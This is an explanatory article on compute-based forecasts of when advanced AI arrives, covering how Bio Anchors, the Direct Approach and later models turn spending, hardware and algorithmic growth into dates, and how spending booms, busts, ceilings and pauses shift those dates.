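# Spending slowdowns and surges in compute-based forecasts of AI arrival dates

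## How a compute-based model turns money into an arrival date

A compute-based timeline model forecasts the year in which advanced AI will arrive, on the premise that computation is the main thing AI developers are short of. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable system and projects how much a developer could buy each year. The forecast date is the first year in which a developer could buy enough. Ajeya Cotra developed the best-known version in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and later modellers have mostly kept her structure and replaced parts of it. Money is one of three quantities that determine how fast the available computation grows, so an investment boom or a collapse in funding moves the forecast date.

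The premise has some support. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gave the main reasons in a 2022 summary of Cotra's report. Many of the methods behind modern AI existed for decades before more computing power made them competitive, and performance improves in a fairly regular way as developers scale up training. Computation is also easy to count, unlike data and ideas. The premise could still be wrong. Karnofsky points out in *Forecasting transformative AI* that a developer must also find a way to give the system a huge number of tries at the task it has to learn, which may be prohibitively difficult even for someone who can pay for all the computing power.

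### From dollars to effective compute

Developers train AI systems largely by trial and error. In Karnofsky's example, a neural network guesses whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat, is told the right answer, adjusts its internal wiring a little, and goes on to the next of a million photographs. The whole process, from random wiring to finished system, is called a training run. The work is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is a single arithmetic operation. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and by 2023 the largest training run used around 10²⁵. Because the figures are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, so an increase from 10²³ to 10²⁵ is two OOM.

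The first step converts a budget into FLOP. For its 2023 Direct Approach model, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run that year cost $61 million. It put hardware price-performance, the number of FLOP a dollar buys, at about 4 × 10¹⁷. Multiplying these gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of physical compute. Developers buy chips rather than FLOP, so the price-performance figure requires some assumptions. Epoch divided the total FLOP a chip performs before its owner replaces it by a chip price of $5,000. In this calculation, the owner replaces a chip after three years if chips improve by 30% a year, and after twelve years if they stop improving.

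*GATE* (2025), the technical paper for a later Epoch model, assumes that doubling a large budget less than doubles the compute it buys. The paper starts from an Nvidia H100 chip, which costs roughly $30,000 and delivers about 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar. That price holds only for small orders. A developer who wants many thousands of chips also pays for cooling, power delivery and fast connections. If the whole world tries to buy at once, the semiconductor supply chain can't expand quickly enough, so each further unit of compute costs more than the last.

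The second step multiplies physical compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for the same performance since some base year. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, illustrates this with one FLOP on 2025 software, which may be worth ten on 2020 software. A model can instead count only physical compute and lower the requirement as algorithms improve. Dividing the requirement by ten gives the same date as multiplying the supply by ten. A shorter post from January 2023, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, describes Cotra's model in this second way. New ideas lower the required compute, bigger training runs raise the compute used, and the forecast date is when the two meet.

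Put together, advanced AI arrives in the first year in which

*spending on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ required FLOP with base-year algorithms.*

### Why the growth rates add

Each factor on the left tends to grow by some percentage a year and not by a fixed amount, so the simplest treatment is to make all three exponentials. Let spending be its present value times 10^(*st*), where *t* is time in years and *s* is the growth rate in OOM a year, and let *h* and *a* be the same rates for hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. When one multiplies powers of ten, the exponents add:

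*effective compute = present effective compute × 10^((s + h + a)t)*

On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis is a factor of ten, this is a straight line with slope *s + h + a*. If the requirement lies *G* OOM above present effective compute, then

*years to arrival = G / (s + h + a).*

Some round numbers may help. Something that doubles every year grows by 0.30 OOM a year (the logarithm of 2), and something that doubles every two and a half years grows by 0.12. Suppose that spending and algorithmic efficiency both double every year, and price-performance every two and a half. The rates add up to 0.72 OOM, roughly a fivefold increase each year, and a threshold six OOM away is a little over eight years off. Now freeze the budget. Hardware and algorithms still contribute 0.42 OOM a year, and the wait grows to about fourteen years. Had the threshold been only three OOM away, the same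 freeze would have cost three years instead of six, so the effect of a freeze depends a good deal on how far off the modeller thinks the goal is. (All this assumes that a frozen budget leaves the other two rates alone. It may not, since researchers also need compute to try out new algorithms.)

Davidson does the same division for the interval between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. He guesses that the second needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, or four OOM more. In a simple version where AI doesn't help with the research, effective compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year at first, then by 0.4 once developers can no longer raise the share of the world's AI chips that they put into their largest run. Growth averages about 0.5 OOM a year, so the interval lasts eight years. In his full simulation with best-guess inputs, AI takes over part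 of the research, growth speeds up, and the interval shrinks to five years.

The arrival date depends heavily on the sum of the growth rates. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year (0.56 orders of magnitude, or OOM), but it actually grew by a factor of about 10.7 (1.03 OOM). At the faster rate, any given gap in effective compute closes in little more than half the time.

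### Five models and what each counts as arrival

Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (TAI is "transformative AI"), is known as Bio Anchors because it uses the human brain as evidence of how much computation general intelligence requires. Her estimates of the requirement range from about 10²⁸ FLOP, based on what one brain does from birth to age 32, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, based on every nervous system in evolutionary history. She weights these estimates and combines them into a single distribution. The arrival date is the year in which a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", one whose copies, in large numbers, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary, the median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post releasing the report, she warned that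 the specific estimates were still "very much in flux".

The Direct Approach estimates the required compute from a scaling law rather than from the brain. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts how a language model's errors shrink as the model and its training data grow. Epoch AI extrapolated it to the point where a human judge would need to read something like a whole scientific paper to tell the model's work from an expert's. Arrival again means transformative AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and it occurs in the first year in which effective compute exceeds the requirement. The median is 2029, with 10% of the probability before 2025 and 10% after 2084. Epoch asked readers to treat this as the result of a well-informed extrapolation, not as its considered view.

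Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, also from 2023, keeps Cotra's distribution over requirements but lets AI speed up research before it can do all of the research itself. The model forecasts the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence), defined as AI that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, "readily" means that using AI for a task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary adjustments within a year. Davidson's median was 2043, compared with 2053 for Bio Anchors by his count. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that John Crox reran the model in 2025 with growth rates from Epoch's data and got 2030.

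GATE, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, is closer to a model of the whole economy. It divides effective compute between training AI and running it. As AI takes over a growing share of the tasks people do for pay, output rises, and some of the extra output goes back into AI. The model produces a rising share of automated tasks rather than a single moment of arrival. Epoch AI said when it announced GATE that even conservative settings give enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, but advised against treating the results as precise predictions.

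*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the most recent of the five, the AI Futures Model of December 2025. Its yardstick is the time horizon rather than the brain. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures time horizons on coding tasks, and the developers extrapolate METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute the first milestone requires. That milestone is an "Automated Coder" that could replace the entire coding staff of an AI project, and later ones run up to superintelligence. With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the developers, the median is late 2030, which he moves to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. The same post gives 2034 as the date of AGI in GATE with median parameters,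 and 2040 in the Full Takeoff Model with the settings Davidson chose.

So these dates don't all mark the same milestone. A system that replaces a company's programmers could exist well before one that does every cognitive task, and Cotra's date is the year in which somebody could pay for the training, even if nobody does. The *Takeoff speeds report* also separates AI that can perform a task from AI that can automate it. If AI can do half of all tasks but there are only enough chips to run one copy, it can't replace the people who do them now, so automation requires money for running AI as well as for training it. Comparing how many years a given shock adds to or takes off each forecast is more informative than comparing the dates themselves, though the number of years also depends on how distant the threshold is.

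### Where a recession would go in

Investment is exogenous if the modeller fixes its path in advance, from past trends or judgement, and endogenous if the model generates the path from AI's progress or investors' expected returns. Cotra's spending path is exogenous. The Direct Approach is close to that, with a growth rate taken from history and a ceiling tied to world output. In *GATE*, a hypothetical "social planner" divides output between consumption, AI and other capital to maximise the present value of all future consumption, so better prospects for automation increase investment in AI. Davidson mixes the two approaches. He assumes a pace at which human investment rises, and automation then raises GDP and training budgets with it. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* treats compute as an input whose growth may slow as chip production, investment or energy runs into limits.

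GATE, an endogenous model, doesn't produce booms and busts by itself, at least in its basic form, because the planner has perfect foresight and the model has no financial markets where a panic could start. Two optional switches can reduce investment, but neither simulates a recession. The first makes the planner unsure how much compute automation will take, and the second makes the planner undervalue the wider benefits of research. Among the exogenous models, Bio Anchors ignores outside events that could hamper development, according to Epoch AI's summary. Epoch AI's Direct Approach simulates many futures, but each draws one underlying growth rate for spending at the start and keeps it throughout, so none contains a boom that turns into a bust. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes a related complaint from Marius Hobbhahn that Cotra entered core variables as single fixed values, not as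 distributions that change over time, and that the result was overconfident.

To estimate what a recession would do, a user therefore has to decide which of the model's inputs it changes. A commenter under *Draft report on AI timelines* made a similar point about data, arguing that someone who thinks it is the real bottleneck can still use Cotra's model by raising the compute requirement and entering the trend they expect in data gathering. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* includes a web page where users can easily change the inputs to the Full Takeoff Model, but it is harder to decide which changes represent a given event. A recession could be entered as a few years of slower growth in AI spending or as slower growth of the whole economy, and a funding boom as faster growth or a one-off jump. A government programme would most naturally raise the ceiling on what a single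 training run may cost, though this could count the programme twice, because Cotra already had megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project in mind when she set her ceiling.

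## Spending as a growth rate with a ceiling

Bio Anchors and the Direct Approach model future spending in much the same way. The modeller sets the initial cost of the largest training run, how fast that cost grows, and the maximum share of economic output it can reach. The modeller can represent a boom or a recession only by changing these numbers or the growth rate of the economy, which moves the spending ceiling.

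### Cotra's path to 2040

Cotra's spending path starts with a $1 billion training run in 2025, measured in 2020 dollars. This covers only the computation for the final run, not salaries, data or smaller preliminary experiments. *Transformative AI and Compute* gives her baseline as AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, whose final run cost roughly $1 million, the most for any published system at the time. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's explanation of the rest. Cotra guessed that companies had already spent $2 million to $8 million on unpublished runs, and she expected at least one $20 million run by the end of 2020 and one $80 million run by the end of 2021. Spending would have to double about every six months to reach $1 billion by 2025, which she thought consistent with the recent pace. She also thought several companies would pay a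 few hundred million dollars for a run on the strength of promising research alone. In 2022, after a market downturn hit technology companies, she called a billion-dollar run by 2025 a little less likely.

For the years after 2025, Cotra stopped extrapolating and estimated how much money a company could raise if it had a chance of training a transformative model. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each held more than $50 billion. Such companies had market values of about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought one of them could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for the project, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. She concluded that a company could spend hundreds of billions on the whole project by 2040. Since a whole project might cost two to ten times as much as the computation for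 its final run, she put the final run at about $100 billion.

Going from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to "about two years" in a passage that Hadshar quotes. Hadshar gives the model's input as 2.5 years. This input is labelled as the doubling time at the start of the period, and Cotra confirmed to Hadshar that it made sense to apply it from 2025 onwards. According to Hadshar, Cotra began with two years and then let the doubling time lengthen as spending approached the ceiling. The label doesn't quite fit this account, because it puts the slower figure at the start, where a curve that flattens should grow fastest. The choice makes a moderate difference. Without a ceiling, the largest run in 2040 costs $64 billion if spending doubles every 2.5 years and $181 billion if it doubles every two years. Cotra's own $100 billion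 lies between the two.

Both doubling times are much longer than the six months that Cotra used for the years before 2025. Spending growth drops from 0.60 OOM a year to between 0.12 and 0.15, so her baseline already contains a large slowdown. That slowdown comes from her judgement about how much companies could raise, not from the ceiling. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that, by her own account, she put most of her time into the compute requirement and relatively little into the spending forecast.

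### Why the ceiling is 1% of GDP

Spending can't double for ever, so Cotra based its ceiling on the largest technological projects of the past. By her figures, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP spread over five years, or roughly 0.3% a year, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6% spread over its four peak years, or roughly 0.9% a year. She assumed that spending on computation for a single training run would not exceed 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy.

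The step from the historical figures to 1% isn't obvious, since a training run is one purchase, while a megaproject takes a great many people years of work. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains part of the step. Cotra expected AI to be worth more, economically and strategically, than either project, and so allowed for spending up to 1% of GDP a year for up to five years, or up to 5% of one year's GDP in total. If the whole project costs five times as much as the computation for its final run, the run gets 1%. Cotra's range for this ratio is two to ten, which would give the run between 2.5% and 0.5% of GDP.

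A reader of the draft objected to basing the ceiling on one country's GDP, arguing that multinational companies would probably do the spending and that their fortunes depend more on the world economy than on any national one. Cotra replied that she had considered world output, but each time she tried it she wanted to lower the percentage, because she expected less coordination across the world than within something the size of a nation. National GDP also offered more historical comparisons. The reader estimated that using world GDP would raise the ceiling by two or three doublings at most, which would let spending grow for another four to six years before reaching it.

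In the same exchange Cotra sketched a method that she thought could replace the percentage. One could estimate the economic surplus that a transformative model would create and the share that the developer would keep, then work out how much a rational firm would invest. The reader doubted that the spending would be rational, since a rich founder might pay for such a project out of an altruistic or exploratory budget. Cotra agreed this could happen but guessed that firms were more likely to invest too little, because they might not be able to raise as much capital as the project was worth.

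If US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020 and grows at 3% a year, as Cotra assumed, the ceiling is about $240 billion in 2025 and $380 billion in 2040. A budget that starts at $1 billion and doubles every 2.5 years reaches the ceiling around 2047, at about $470 billion. If it doubles every two years, it gets there in 2042. These dates assume that spending grows at a constant rate until it hits the ceiling, whereas Cotra used a logistic curve, in which growth slows earlier. Once at the ceiling, spending grows only as fast as GDP, by 3% or 0.013 OOM a year, and doubles every 23 years.

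The price of computation and the compute requirement keep falling for a while after spending reaches its ceiling. Cotra assumed that the price halves every 2.5 years, or 0.12 OOM a year. Her halving times for the compute requirement ranged from two to 3.5 years, depending on the biological anchor, and 2.5 years is a reasonable middle value. Effective compute then grows by about 0.37 OOM a year before spending reaches the ceiling and 0.25 afterwards, so a tenfold increase takes four years instead of less than three. The median forecast of 2052 falls after spending reaches the ceiling, so the ceiling's height affects at least the later half of the distribution. A ceiling ten times lower would delay those dates by about four years.

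The best argument against the 1% figure is that it leaves out what AI might do to the economy before anyone trains a transformative model. Some forecasters raised this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 exercise in which 169 people estimated several of Cotra's inputs, among other things. Hadshar reports that one forecast allowed for an AI-driven economic explosion, with almost unlimited resources for the largest project. Other participants gave reasons for a lower limit that were unrelated to GDP. They thought it unwise to train for longer than a few months, and a developer can do only so much in parallel in that time. Developers might also shift to modular systems, and total spending could then rise a great deal while each run stayed small. In that case, a ceiling on the cost of one run would be a poor guide to how much AI research the money buys.

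### The Direct Approach equations

Epoch AI ties the Direct Approach's ceiling to world output and leaves its height uncertain. Each simulated future draws a growth rate for world output, *r_P*, a growth rate for spending, *r_S*, and a maximum share of world output, *p*, all in per cent. World output *P* starts at $117 trillion in 2023, and the uncapped spending trend *S* starts at $60 million. Each year they grow:

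*P(t+1) = (1 + r_P/100) × P(t)*

*S(t+1) = (1 + r_S/100) × S(t)*

Actual spending on the largest run, *I*, follows from both:

*I(t+1) = κ(S(t), (p/100) × P(t)),* where *κ(v, l) = l × (1 − exp(−v/l)).*

The function κ takes the trend value of spending, *v*, and holds it below a ceiling, *l*. When the trend is small compared with the ceiling, κ hardly changes it. Actual spending is 5% below trend when the trend is a tenth of the ceiling, and 21% below when it is half. When the trend reaches the ceiling, spending is at 63% of the ceiling (1 − 1/e). It rises to 86% when the trend is twice the ceiling and 95% when it is three times the ceiling. Even when the trend reaches the ceiling, spending is only 0.2 OOM below a path that follows the trend up to the ceiling and then stays there.

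Algorithmic efficiency *A* follows the same function, growing by a fixed number of OOM a year towards a limit. The median limit in Epoch's appendix is about 5.2 OOM. In the model, AI arrives in the first year when *A × I × F* exceeds the requirement, where *F* is FLOP per dollar.

Epoch's distribution for the ceiling is very wide, with an 80% confidence interval from 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output. In the appendix, the distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the share follows a bell curve, and its median is e^(−1.96)%, or 0.14%. For 2023, the median is $165 billion and the interval runs from $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP is roughly $230 billion for the same year, or 0.2% of world output. The two central ceilings are similar in dollars because Epoch applies a smaller percentage to a larger total.

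### The revision of October 2023

Until October 2023, Epoch assumed with 80% confidence that spending would grow by 34% to 91% a year. It then raised the interval to 146% to 246%. According to the Epoch AI update log, the older figures followed the trend for the very largest training runs, and Epoch had come to think the trend for all significant runs in its dataset was a sounder basis. The midpoint of the interval rose from about 63% a year (0.21 OOM) to 196% (0.47 OOM).

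A trend fitted to a handful of record-setting runs is imprecise because it rests on very few data points, as the width of Epoch's historical range for large-scale runs shows (26% to 151% a year between 2015 and 2022). But the equations use the cost of the largest run. If smaller developers were catching up with the leaders in those years, spending on significant runs in general would have grown faster than spending on the largest runs, and the revised rate would be too high. The new interval starts near the top of the historical range for large-scale runs.

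Epoch revised its estimate of algorithmic progress at the same time. The previous interval was 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year. The current one is 0.244 to 0.775, with a central estimate of 0.4, and is based on research on computer vision. A separate multiplier then adjusts this rate for differences between computer vision and potentially transformative systems.

The appendix does not reflect these changes. Its spending growth still has a mean of 62.7% and a standard deviation of 22.3, which reproduces the old interval of 34% to 91%. Its algorithmic figures are older still and match an internal poll that Epoch had replaced in July 2023. Two of the hardware formulas also appear to contain misprints. One takes the larger of two numbers, although a cap on chip specialisation requires the smaller. The other uses the ratio of one year's chip speed to the previous year's, although the accompanying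 note describes percentage growth. Epoch's published code is therefore a better starting point for reproducing the forecast, since a simulation built from the printed appendix would have spending growing at about a third of the current rate.

The table below compares the central spending paths, calculated by hand from the inputs above rather than taken from either model's output. For the Direct Approach, it uses the median ceiling and assumes that world output grows 2.58% a year, the mean in the appendix. The Bio Anchors row leaves out the ceiling; including it would lower the 2040 figure somewhat.

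| Cost of the largest run | 2025 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors, doubling every 2.5 years | $1 billion | $4 billion | $64 billion |
| Direct Approach, before the revision | $0.16 billion | $1.8 billion | $155 billion |
| Direct Approach, after the revision | $0.53 billion | $91 billion | $254 billion |

The revision multiplies spending in 2030 by about fifty and spending in 2040 by only 1.6. Spending reaches the ceiling in seven and a half years at the new growth rate, compared with about seventeen at the old one. After 2030, the central path therefore depends almost entirely on the ceiling, the input for which Epoch had the least data.

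### A central case, before and after

A rough hand calculation can estimate how far the faster spending growth moves the arrival date, using only the growth rates and a compute requirement. Every input except spending growth is again held fixed. Algorithmic efficiency grows by 0.27 OOM a year, which is Epoch's central 0.4 multiplied by the median adjustment for potentially transformative systems, about 0.66. Hardware grows by 0.22 OOM a year, of which 0.12 represents chips whose performance doubles every two and a half years and 0.10 is the appendix's median for specialised chip designs. Together, algorithms and hardware add 0.49 OOM a year. The calculation ignores the limits on algorithms and specialisation, which would make little difference over these periods.

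Suppose the requirement is six OOM above the effective compute of 2023, at about 2.4 × 10³¹ FLOP. With the old spending growth, the combined growth rate is 0.70 OOM a year and the budget stays well below the ceiling, so the wait is 6/0.70, or 8.6 years. With the new spending growth, the combined rate is 0.96 OOM a year. That would give a wait of 6.2 years, but spending growth slows near the ceiling, which extends the wait to 6.3. More than doubling the growth rate of spending, in OOM terms, therefore moves the date from about 2031 or 2032 to 2029, a little over two years earlier.

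For a requirement ten OOM away, the gain is smaller: the old growth rate gives 14.3 years and the new one 13.1. Spending on the faster path reaches its ceiling after seven or eight years, and further progress comes only from hardware and algorithms, while spending on the slower path is still growing toward the ceiling. For a requirement twelve OOM away, the two dates are about four months apart, and for larger requirements they coincide because spending has reached the ceiling on both paths by then.

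Epoch's published forecast moved by seven years, much more than the two years that faster spending growth accounts for in the central case. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* records that an earlier default version of the model had a median of 2036 and a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050. Epoch AI now gives 2029 and 85%. Spending doesn't account for the whole shift, because Epoch raised its assumed rate of algorithmic progress in the same revision. Until January 2024, Epoch also rescaled the distribution as though transformative AI were certain to arrive by 2100. It has since dropped that step, which by itself would make the median later. The simulation includes many futures in which hardware and algorithms improve more slowly than in the central case, and in those a given rise in spending growth brings the arrival date forward by more.

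### Low ceilings as hidden slowdowns

A modeller can also delay the forecast arrival date without explicitly modelling a spending slowdown, by setting a low ceiling on spending. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, for example, has spending level off at $100 billion (about a thousandth of world output) in one scenario and $1 billion (about a hundred-thousandth) in the other. The lower ceiling equals Cotra's starting point for 2025. Such caution makes sense when looking for upper bounds, because a low ceiling makes it hard to argue that the resulting date is too early, but it becomes a problem if someone uses the figure in a central forecast.

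The same hand calculation gives the size of the effect. The spending ceilings are in 2023 dollars and rise with world output. Each entry is the number of years from 2023 until AI arrives.

| Spending growth and ceiling | Requirement six OOM away | Requirement ten OOM away |
|---|---|---|
| 63% a year, $165 billion | 8.6 | 14.3 |
| 196% a year, $165 billion | 6.3 | 13.1 |
| 196% a year, $16 billion | 7.1 | 15.1 |
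| 196% a year, $1 billion | 9.5 | 17.5 |

With a ceiling of $1 billion, spending stops growing faster than the economy in mid-2025. The nearer requirement is then met more than three years later than with the median ceiling. This is even later than under the old growth rate, so a low enough ceiling more than cancels the October revision. The $16 billion ceiling, at the bottom of Epoch's 80% range, delays the nearer requirement by about one year and the more distant one by about two. Under these growth rates, each tenfold reduction in the ceiling adds about two years once spending has levelled off.

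A low ceiling also distorts any comparison between a baseline and a slowdown scenario. Suppose an analyst uses the revised growth rate and the $16 billion ceiling, then models a slowdown in which AI spending grows only as fast as the economy from 2032. The slowdown will barely change the forecast arrival dates, because spending in the baseline has already slowed to that rate. The analyst could then wrongly conclude that arrival dates are insensitive to investment.

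### Why neither curve can show a bust

Neither module, as it stands, can make spending fall and then rise again, as it would in a funding collapse followed by a recovery. In Bio Anchors the user can lower the starting budget, lengthen the doubling time or reduce GDP growth, but each of these settings applies to the whole period from 2025 to 2100. Spending also follows a single path with no range of uncertainty around it, so the forecast doesn't include a bust even as an unlikely case.

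Each future in the Direct Approach keeps the growth rate sampled at the start, and κ always rises when the trend rises, so in a growing economy spending can fall only if *r_S* is negative. According to the appendix, Epoch AI cuts off the distributions for spending growth and world output growth at −1. Since both rates are percentages, spending in the worst possible future shrinks by 1% a year forever. No future therefore resembles an AI winter, a period in which funding and interest collapse.

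The obvious fix is to let *r_S* vary from year to year, which takes only a few lines of code. This works while spending is far below the ceiling. In 2026, on the central path after the revision, a 90% fall in the trend *S* cuts actual spending by almost exactly 90%. The fix stops working later because *S* keeps growing exponentially after actual spending has levelled off. By 2035, *S* is about 120 times the ceiling. A 90% crash that year reduces it to twelve times the ceiling, but κ still returns practically the whole ceiling, so actual spending barely changes.

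To model a bust in those years, the user has to lower the ceiling for as long as the bust lasts, by reducing either *p* or world output. This changes what the ceiling means. Cotra and Epoch both introduced it as the most that anyone would ever spend, but it now has to represent what investors are willing to spend in a particular bad year.

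## Booms, busts and pauses as parameter changes

Dividing the gap in effective compute (*G*) by the combined growth rate of spending, hardware and algorithms (*R* = *s + h + a*) also gives a rough estimate of how a boom, bust or pause would change the arrival date. Each of these events changes either one of the growth rates, permanently or for a few years, or the level of spending from which growth continues.

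*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on Davidson's framework, gives a range of estimates for how long AI would take to go from automating a fifth of tasks to automating all of them, the interval Davidson studied. A gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) at 1.3 OOM a year takes about three years, and a gap of 8 OOM at 0.5 OOM a year takes sixteen. For the decade before that interval, the slides estimate growth of about 0.5 OOM a year from spending, 0.1 from cheaper compute and 0.4 from better algorithms.

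The example in this section uses similar round numbers, chosen as illustrations rather than estimates: *s* = 0.4, *h* = 0.15 and *a* = 0.45. They add up to one OOM a year, so a gap of four OOM takes four years to close. Shocks begin today unless the text gives another date.

Some forecasters handle such events without changing any parameter. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* accounts for economic disruption, pandemics and wars by adjusting the final probability distribution, since Cotra's model has no parameter for them. That is reasonable for an overall forecast, but it doesn't show how much a particular recession would change the forecast.

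### Slower or faster growth for good

Suppose that one of the growth rates falls by *d* OOM a year and never recovers. Arrival then takes *G/(R − d)* years, and the delay is

*G/(R − d) − G/R = G × d / (R × (R − d)).*

Halving spending growth lowers the total from 1.0 to 0.8 OOM per year, so the four OOM take five years instead of four. Halving algorithmic growth lowers the total by 0.225 and adds a delay of 1.2 years, while halving hardware growth lowers it by only 0.075 and adds 0.3 years. A lasting slowdown can also happen without a crash. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts one because AI projects take longer and longer to complete.

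Because *G* multiplies the whole expression, the delay is proportional to the remaining gap. With a gap of twelve OOM, the same three changes cause delays of 3.0, 3.5 and 1.0 years.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found the same pattern in a more detailed forecast. They used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In their forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, four years later than the old trend implies. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is shorter for the less reliable system because it arrives earlier, so more of the progress towards it happens while compute is still growing quickly.

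If a slowdown starts later, *G* in the delay formula is the gap that remains on the day it starts. Thresholds that developers cross before that day are not delayed. If spending growth halves two years from now, the four-OOM threshold arrives half a year late and the twelve-OOM threshold two and a half years late.

A permanent slump in spending growth delays arrival by more than an equally large permanent boom hastens it. If growth doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, AI arrives in 2.9 years, 1.1 years sooner than at the original rate. If growth stops, AI arrives in 6.7 years, 2.7 years later than at the original rate. The delay is larger because the slower path leaves more years in which the missing growth matters. A forecaster who considers the two outcomes equally likely should therefore expect an average wait of 4.8 years, even though the average growth rate is still 0.4.

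The delay also depends on how fast the other inputs are growing. The slides forecast that spending growth will fall from 0.5 to 0.3 OOM a year as budgets and the supply of AI chips run into limits. If hardware and algorithms kept improving at their past rates, this would add about 0.9 years to the time needed to close a 3.5-OOM gap. But the slides also forecast that AI will speed up research, raising hardware growth to 0.2 OOM a year and algorithmic growth to 0.8. At those rates, the same fall in spending growth would add only about 0.4 years.

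### Freezes and pauses

In a freeze, the budget for the largest run stays constant for *k* years and then grows again at its old rate. Developers lose the *k × s* OOM that spending would have contributed, and making up that much effective compute takes

*k × s / R* years.

A two-year spending freeze therefore delays the arrival date by 0.8 years. The delay is shorter than the freeze because hardware and algorithms keep improving in the meantime. The formula doesn't contain *G*, so the delay is still 0.8 years when the threshold is twelve OOM away.

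This holds only if the freeze ends before AI arrives. Effective compute still grows by 1.2 OOM during the two-year freeze, so developers cross the threshold before the freeze ends if they are less than 1.2 OOM away when it begins. A freeze that begins a year before the expected arrival delays AI by eight months, and one that begins six months before delays it by four.

A pause in AI development is harder to translate into parameter changes, because it could stop growth in one input or several. If only spending growth stops, the pause is a freeze. If researchers also stop improving algorithms, a two-year pause delays arrival by 2 × 0.85, or 1.7 years, and if chip designers stop as well, the delay is the full two years. A regulator might instead limit the size of training runs while companies' willingness to spend keeps growing as before. When the limit ends, companies can immediately pay for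 the run they would have trained without it, so in the simple model the limit causes no delay if it ends before the original arrival date.

Gan (2026) derives a case between these extremes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model covers the period from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In Gan's scenario, this period lasts eighteen months at full speed. A lab's compute doubles every six months whether or not the lab is doing capability research. Quadrupling the compute used for that research doubles its speed.

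Now let the lab stop capability research for *δ* months, starting in month *z*. The next milestone arrives *δ* months late, since nothing happens in the meantime. But the lab resumes with more compute than it had when it stopped, so it gets through every later stage faster than it would have done. If a later milestone was due in month *t*, its new date *t′* follows from

*e^(γt′) = e^(γt) + e^(γ(z+δ)) − e^(γz),*

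where *γ* is the rate at which growing compute speeds up research. In Gan's scenario, that effect doubles the speed every twelve months. A year-long pause at the very start then moves the end of the period from month 18 to about month 23, a delay of five months. The same pause starting in month 12 delays the end by about nine months, because the lab has less of the path left on which to use its extra compute.

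This result differs from the simple formula because research in Gan's model accumulates over time. A lab still has to do the research it missed, although extra compute can speed it up. The result also depends on compute growing throughout the pause, which requires continued spending. If investors stopped buying chips when the lab stopped its research, the lab would resume with the compute it had when it paused, and every later milestone would be a full year late.

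### One-off cuts and jumps

A level shock moves spending up or down once, after which spending grows at the old rate from the new level. A cut by a factor of *f* delays arrival by log₁₀(*f*)/*R*. In the example, a tenfold cut removes one OOM and delays arrival by one year, while halving the budget removes 0.30 OOM and delays arrival by less than four months. Even a large cut can therefore have a modest effect on the forecast.

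The developer keeps the models it has already trained, but it can't afford a better one until improvements in hardware and algorithms, together with renewed spending growth, have made up for the missing order of magnitude, which takes a year. In this scenario, spending stays at a tenth of what it would otherwise have been, even after growth resumes.

A tenfold jump in training compute brings arrival forward by a year. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes one way this could happen quickly, which is for developers to put a larger fraction of the world's existing chips into training runs. This shift is central to Davidson's scenarios where AI goes from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them in under a year.

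The timing of a level shock hardly matters until shortly before arrival. A tenfold cut delays arrival by a full year whether it comes today or the day before developers would have crossed the threshold, but it has no effect on the date if it comes the day after. A tenfold jump can't save more time than is left, so one that comes six months before the expected date saves only six months.

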